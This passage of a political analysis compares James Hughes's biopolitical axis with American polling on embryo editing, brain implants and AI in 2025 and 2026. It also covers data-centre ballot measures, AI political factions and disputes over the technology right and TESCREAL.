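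Religion divided people on all three. Pew Research Center found that highly religious respondents called widespread embryo editing a bad idea for society by 46% to 14%, while the least religious called it a good idea by 43% to 20%. The difference by education was smaller. People with some college experience leaned slightly in favour, and those with a high school diploma or less leaned against. Pew also reported in *What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement* (2022) that highly religious people were 15 to 20 percentage points less likely to be excited about each of six goals, including sharper hearing and a much longer life.

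These results give some support to the idea that views on different enhancements are correlated, since religion shifts opinion in the same direction each time. But religion is also central to the cultural axis, so they support Hughes's retraction as well. Figures for whole groups cannot show whether the people who accept gene editing are the same people who accept brain chips.

Brain chips divided secular people much more evenly than religious ones. According to Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants*, 81% of highly religious respondents said that widespread use of the chips would be meddling with nature and would cross a line. Among the least religious, 50% agreed and 49% saw the chips as one more way people try to better themselves. This resembles the 2009 map, with cultural conservatives mostly on one side and cultural progressives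 on both. Hughes's retraction therefore goes too far in the case of secular Americans, since knowing that they are secular hardly helps predict their view of the chips.

Devout Americans also differ among themselves. Pew Research Center reported in *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements such as brain implants* (2022) that 72% of white evangelical Protestants thought editing embryos to prevent disease crossed a line, compared with 57% of Black Protestants and 51% of Catholics. The Catholic figure is surprisingly low given that Catholic leaders oppose destroying embryos, which suggests that many believers do not take their view of enhancement from their clergy.

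Support depended more on a technology's purpose than on the technique. Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans favoured gene editing to treat a disease a person already has, while 74% opposed using it to make a baby more attractive. It also found that 77% favoured brain implants to help paralysed people move, but only 13% thought chips for faster thinking would be good for society. Most Americans draw the line between therapy and enhancement that Hughes wanted health systems to abandon. He could place these people in the middle of his axis, but their answers depend more on what a technology is for than on a general attitude to altering the body.

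The parties divided sharply over regulation. If embryo editing became widespread, 62% of Republicans would worry more about too much government regulation, and 63% of Democrats about too little. The split on brain chips was almost the same. Pew Research Center connects this with the parties' broader views on regulation, which would put it on the economic axis. It also works against the effect of religion, since a devout Republican may think that embryo editing crosses a line and still distrust the agency that would regulate it. Hughes's retraction concentrates on culture and leaves out this economic side.

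### Gene editing and party in 2025

A newer survey shows a clear party difference on gene editing itself. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing*, Renner, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,517 American adults online in October 2025 and asked, among other things, whether they supported federal funding for research involving human gene editing.

| Group | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
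| Democrats | 54% | 27% |
| Independents | 37% | 44% |
| Republicans | 29% | 55% |
| Atheists and agnostics | 60% | 21% |
| Catholics | 41% | 42% |
| Other Christians, mostly Protestant | 32% | 51% |
| Four-year college degree or more | 50% | 35% |
| High school or less | 34% | 47% |
| High regard for science | 60% | 25% |
| Low regard for science | 20% | 66% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is 25 points, similar to the gap between atheists and Protestants and wider than the 15 points between the most and least educated. Any Republican dislike of federal spending explains little of the difference. When Renner and colleagues asked about research funded by industry, Republican support rose only to 33%, against 53% among Democrats.

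The gap is widest on regard for science, at 40 points. This fits Hughes's explanation better than his own job figures do. But the comparison is partly circular, because the researchers' measure combines trust in science and deference to scientists with confidence that science and technology benefit society. People with that confidence will tend to support research.

If we leave out independents and count neutral answers as not supporting, the method in the invented example gives a correlation of about 0.25 between party and support for federal funding. Party therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation. Party is related to opinion on gene editing but does not determine it, since more than a quarter of Republicans support the research and more than a quarter of Democrats oppose it. A party label also mixes economic and cultural views, so we can't tell from the correlation which of the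 two older axes is responsible.

Someone can also support research without supporting enhancement, for example if they only want a cure for sickle cell disease. In the same survey, 48% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that humanity should not have the power to edit the germline, and 29% thought humanity had a moral obligation to take advantage of it.

Embryo screening, which selects among embryos without changing them, is closer to ordinary use. In a survey led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and published in 2024, three in four American adults supported screening embryos for risk of conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and depression. With support that high, the issue cannot divide the country cleanly between left and right. If each side made up half the sample, at least half of each must have been in favour.

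The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank, presented a less favourable picture after polling 1,100 people with YouGov. EPPC (2025) announced that four in five voters had "deep concerns" about screening, but the finding it listed was "at least some concerns". The two polls are compatible, since a person can support a test and worry about where it will lead. EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* calls on a "pro-family, pro-life Congress" to ban or regulate some of the tests, and objects that clinics discard embryos with poor results. EPPC is organising politically around reproductive technology, but it is a conservative group using the arguments of the abortion dispute, not a new coalition like those Rifkin tried to build.

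### Carrico's earlier objection

Dale Carrico had doubted the axis from the start, for a different reason. Carrico (2004), then a fellow of Hughes's think tank, argued in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* that a person's attitude to cloning or the genetic testing of embryos does not reveal what they think of automation, artificial intelligence or space elevators. He used the words "bioconservative" and "tech-progressive" himself to describe general sensibilities, but denied that they divided people into "two perfectly separate tribes". He thought many people would take a bioconservative position on one issue and a tech-progressive position on another.

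Carrico was therefore denying that people's views on different technologies are related, while Hughes later concluded that they are, and that culture shapes them. These objections partly conflict, because if cultural attitudes strongly shape a person's view of every new technology, their view of one should help predict their view of the next. Pew's findings about purpose support Carrico, while its findings about religion support Hughes. Some of Carrico's examples, such as space elevators, are also irrelevant because they were never among Hughes's five disputes.

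The disagreement affected whom the left should work with. Carrico refused to ally with libertarians and, according to Hughes, with left-wing bioconservatives too, whereas left-wing transhumanists saw chances to work with both on particular issues. Carrico's definition of his own position helps to explain his refusal. He wrote that tech-progressives think technology liberates people when accountable authorities regulate it and share its costs, risks and benefits fairly. For Carrico, these conditions make the technology worth supporting, so a libertarian who rejects them does not share even part of his view. Hughes could reply that a libertarian's vote against a ban on embryo editing counts as much as anyone else's, though libertarians and the left would probably disagree over who should pay for the editing.

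By 2020 Hughes had turned to culturally conservative workers as possible allies. He hoped that his old programme of universal access and a basic income would win them back to the left. He thought affluent voters could welcome anti-ageing drugs without such promises, because they were sure of getting the drugs eventually.

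## Does the scheme describe the politics of AI?

Hughes included artificial intelligence in biopolitics from the start, because a self-aware machine would be a person under his theory of rights. But most of his examples were changes to human beings. For those, a single attitude could settle whether to create minds greater than human ones, whether non-human minds can have rights, and how fast to proceed and under what controls. Someone who wants people to be free to raise their own intelligence will usually want them to keep their rights afterwards, and will oppose a ban.

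With AI, a person can side with Hughes's transhumanists on one question and with his bioconservatives on another. A person who takes a memory drug was a citizen before taking it, but a machine mind does not exist until engineers build it, so people can ask whether it should exist at all. Someone who believes that machines could suffer, for example, may conclude that nobody should build them. Someone who sees machines as tools, which nobody can wrong, may want superhuman ones as soon as possible. A third person may look forward to superhuman machines but want companies to wait 20 years, until engineers know how to control them.

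### Hughes's own answers

Hughes also gave different answers on whether to protect machine minds and whether to make them. In *J. Hughes on democratic transhumanism, personhood, and AI*, an interview with Dvorsky (2012), he wanted the law to protect all self-aware persons, including machine minds, but advised against making such minds. He said a machine with a will of its own could endanger the people it served, and a hostile superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, could threaten life as we understand it.

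He also thought that engineers owed it to the machines not to make them self-aware. A self-aware machine might have desires that its owners thwarted, which would make it a slave. Or its designers might build it to want only to serve, which Hughes considered perhaps even worse. His belief that machines can have rights was therefore one of his reasons for not building self-aware ones.

Hughes was more hopeful about machine minds that came from human brains, either through implants or by copying a brain into a computer. He expected these to keep enough human traits to become fellow citizens. He thought a mind that developed in silicon would more likely be a tool, or a being that people "can't communicate or co-exist with". This explains how he could welcome enhanced humans and fear artificial minds of similar ability, but it also puts him at both ends of his own axis on creating greater minds.

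If self-aware machines appeared anyway and posed no catastrophic threat, Hughes wanted society to work out which of them could "fit into the social order" as citizens with rights. This adds a safety condition to his theory of personhood, since a dangerous human being is still a person. He could reply that states imprison dangerous people without denying that they are persons, but a state can do this only while it is stronger than the prisoner. In the interview with Vilaça and colleagues, he left out this condition, saying he would like every creature to have equal rights, "whether they are in silicon or biology".

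Hughes separates the questions further after Donald Trump's election in November 2024. In IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, apparently written in early 2025, he rejects "laissez-faire accelerationism". He calls the European Union's AI rules a good start, and wants governments to try public ownership of the most powerful models or regulate them as public utilities. His reason is that billions of people produced the writing and other work that companies used to build these models, so those people deserve a say in how the models work and a share of the profits.

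For medicine he asks for the opposite, looser rules on enhancement and longevity therapies. He also lists reversing ageing, exploring space and developing artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can) among the "moonshot opportunities" for public science and industrial policy. Hughes would thus have governments speed up anti-ageing drugs, restrain AI companies and support AI development themselves, a combination that doesn't fit on a single scale from acceptance to refusal.

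In 2026 Hughes spoke mainly about ownership. In its May Day newsletter, IEET (2026) described a talk in which he proposed AI as a public utility and "universal basic compute", a guaranteed share of computing power for everyone. He also argued that algorithms are easier to correct than biased human institutions. The same newsletter announced that he and Nir Eisikovits would record a podcast on AI and existential risk before an audience on 30 May, and it recommended a forum on the same risk held by the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. But Hughes did not join the campaign to stop data centres, which house the computers AI companies need. He and a colleague wanted the campaign to push for greener and more modern energy infrastructure instead.

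### Opponents of AI from left and right

Alliances like those Rifkin tried to build against cloning have appeared around AI. On 15 September 2026 Sanders shared a stage in Washington with Steve Bannon, a nationalist who had advised Trump in the White House. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the event, called the "Pro-Human Assembly". *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that both men demanded tougher restrictions and attacked the power of the technology industry. Sanders called AI regulation "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

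Sanders and Bannon wanted opposite policies on China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, and announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) also describes a sign of changing alliances, but calls the two men's proposals "far apart". Their disagreement follows the cultural axis, which has nationalists at one end. Rifkin's Catholic and feminist allies opposed surrogate motherhood for different reasons, whereas Sanders and Bannon share some of their reasons but disagree about what governments should do.

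Polls show a similar mixture of agreement and division among the public. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026). Four months earlier, YouGov (2026) found a much smaller gap between the parties, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly.

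If we treat the parties as equal in size and calculate as before, the correlation with party is about 0.23 in the AP-NORC poll and 0.05 in YouGov's. Party accounts for about 5% of the variation in the first and almost none in the second. On this measure, opinion about the speed of AI is at least as independent of party as opinion about gene editing.

The gap may have grown because Trump publicly opposed a slowdown as the election approached. The apparent growth may also come from differences in how the two organisations find respondents and word their questions. If the gap did grow, AI was starting to become a partisan issue, much as Hughes said biotechnology had become part of the culture wars.

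Even an independent division over AI would be Hughes's biopolitical axis only if the people who worried about AI also tended to reject enhancement. The party figures suggest that they don't. Renner and colleagues found Democrats much more favourable than Republicans to gene editing research, but in the AP-NORC poll Democrats were also more worried about the pace of AI. If one attitude governed both subjects, we would expect the same party to be more cautious about both.

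The public also leans away from the accelerationist end. Only 8% in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too slowly, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 2% thought so in a Pew survey that February. Accelerationists have money and influence but hardly any voters, so the main division among ordinary people is between those who want AI to slow down and those who are content with its speed or unsure.

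Familiar party divisions return when pollsters ask what the government should try to achieve on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story on the poll, reports that Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats more about the environment. Similar shares of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. According to Labow, 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

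### Data centres and the midterm elections

In November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures that affected data centres, and opponents of development won 40. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, counts 27 measures that restricted or expressed opposition to data centres, all approved, and 13 that would have helped developers, all rejected. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek panel that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the areas that voted for restrictions.

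Persily was comparing places, so his observation doesn't prove that neighbours from opposite parties voted alike. A vote against a data centre also isn't evidence of what the voter thinks of superhuman minds. People complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, participants called the centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. When they heard that data centres also support services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some replied that those already worked well enough. A person could hold all these opinions, use a chatbot every day and have no objection to brain implants.

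Accounts conflict on how far AI influenced the congressional elections. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. An NBC exit poll supports this: 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in Buchanan's post-election survey, AI ranked last among the issues that drove votes, at 1%.

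Before the election, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) had collected similarly low figures in *Was this the AI election?*, written for the newsletter Transformer. Fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll, and 3% called AI the country's biggest problem in a Reuters/Ipsos poll. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

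Much of the conflict between these figures comes from the polls asking different questions. Suppose a woman votes mainly on the cost of living and blames a new data centre for her electricity bill. A pollster who asks for her most important issue records the economy, while one who asks whether AI was a major factor in her vote may record a yes. Hashim and colleagues describe AI as feeding wider worries about jobs, bills and corruption. This makes both sets of figures believable, but it also places much of AI's electoral effect on the economic axis.

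The campaigns did not divide into supporters and opponents of AI either. Democrats attacked Republicans for supporting tax breaks for data centre developers, and a Trump-backed political fund attacked Democrats for their own ties to data centres. When the parties accuse each other of being too friendly to an industry, voters who dislike it cannot easily express their dislike by choosing a party.

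### Six factions

Donors and campaigners divide more clearly than voters. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide updated three days after the election, identifies six groups: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Three of them spent heavily on the elections.

| Faction | View of AI | Main backers | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | It will bring abundance, and regulation helps China | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Lost the three competitive races it chose |
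| AI Safety | It could be catastrophic, so leading companies need binding rules now | The AI company Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
| AI Populists | The problem is who controls it | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | The candidate it opposed lost in all 11 cases |

The Tech Right and AI Safety groups each funded candidates from both parties, as we would expect if AI cut across party lines. The election results followed party lines more closely than the funding did. Gage warns that most of the AI Populists' targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the national swing. The same swing may explain why the Republicans funded by AI Safety groups did badly.

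The six groups are hard to place on a single axis because they disagree about different things, although a person could rank them from most to least favourable to regulation. Anthropic builds some of the most advanced AI in the world and pays for campaigns to regulate it, so it is close to the Tech Right on creating powerful minds but not on controls. The AI Populists object to AI's owners. They could accept the same technology from a public body, as Hughes does, and their position requires no view about human nature or the rights of machines. On data centres they agree with the MAGA Populists, the right-wing voters who also distrust large technology companies.

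### Does acceptance of AI follow cultural liberalism?

Hughes later held that culturally cosmopolitan people accept new technologies more readily. He told Vilaça and colleagues that people at the other end of the cultural scale were more likely to believe "wild conspiracy theories" about these technologies.

The AI polls of 2026 mostly show the opposite pattern. Democrats are on average more culturally liberal than Republicans, and more of them think AI is moving too fast. Young adults are more secular and liberal than their elders, yet Gallup (2026) found that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 believed AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the youngest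 adults were the most pessimistic about jobs. YouGov's poll is a partial exception, with 28% of respondents under 45 content with the pace of AI, compared with 18% of older respondents.

Hughes has a reasonable defence. He said that cultural liberals would find AI "manageable", and a person can believe that while wanting its development to slow until it is regulated. Democrats may also be reacting to Trump's refusal to regulate. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal that suggests trust depends partly on who is in office. Party and age are also rough substitutes for cultural views. A better test would compare religious and secular people within each party, because religion divided Americans most consistently over brain chips and embryo editing.

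His claim fits left-wing intellectuals less well, who are about as educated and secular as any group in the country. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes magazines including The Nation and N+1, which treat language models as little more than machines for predicting the next word. It contrasts them with the right, where accelerationists and Bannon's followers agree on little except that AI is real. The essay relies mostly on selected quotations, and it makes exceptions for Sanders and other politicians. But it identifies a disagreement that Hughes's scheme has no place for, because people who think AI is just autocomplete have no reason to ask whether it might surpass humanity or deserve rights.

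### The technology right

Some of AI's most enthusiastic supporters have allied themselves with Trump's nationalist movement. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas traces their outlook to FM-2030's "upwing" politics. The transhumanists Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later proposed "up" and "down" as the political poles of the future, with believers in technological risk-taking in the "up" camp and environmentalists and advocates of precaution in the "down" camp. Thomas argues that upwing thinking has become useful to authoritarians.

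His examples include Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists sustainability and "tech ethics" among its enemies and the fascist writer Filippo Marinetti among its "patron saints". Another is the investor Peter Thiel, who doubts that freedom and democracy are compatible and has funded Curtis Yarvin, an advocate of government by chief executives or monarchs. Thomas also explains why the ideas might lead in this direction. People who think greater intelligence will solve every problem may see voters as too stupid to be trusted with the future. And if the future could contain trillions of digital minds, present injustices can seem trivial.

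This is persuasive about certain rich men, but it doesn't show that hope for a posthuman future makes people authoritarian. Thomas himself lists the socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal among transhumanism's forerunners, and credits Hughes with helping to build its social democratic wing. He also describes a split over AI between two groups of optimists. Both hope for minds far greater than ours, but they disagree about how fast to build them. Effective accelerationists want companies to develop artificial general intelligence without oversight. Longtermists, whom the accelerationists dismiss as "doomers", give great moral weight to the distant future and fear that superintelligence could destroy it.

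Hughes abandoned the third axis partly because fascist transhumanists had not appeared, so the technology right is awkward for his later view too. By 2026 he was lecturing on "AI Fascism", and his institute wrote in its newsletter that the software company Palantir had embraced a "techno-libertarian/authoritarian" agenda. He could answer that the technology right consists of the libertarian transhumanists on his original map, who have changed allies to avoid regulation and taxes. That may be true of many investors, but if so, their economic interests are a better guide to their politics than any cosmopolitan outlook.

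Hughes has resisted going further and blaming transhumanism as a whole. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share roots in eugenics and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, and later discussed the acronym on the podcast Bungacast. The questions discussed included whether worrying about future transhumanism distracts from present technologies, and what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" would be.

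Hughes's surveys partly support the reply, since left-wing members outnumbered libertarians in the World Transhumanist Association in 2005. The quarrel between accelerationists and longtermists is another reason not to treat all these movements as one. But membership numbers do not measure influence. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to the Tech Right's political network, and Thomas's argument concerns people who can afford such donations.
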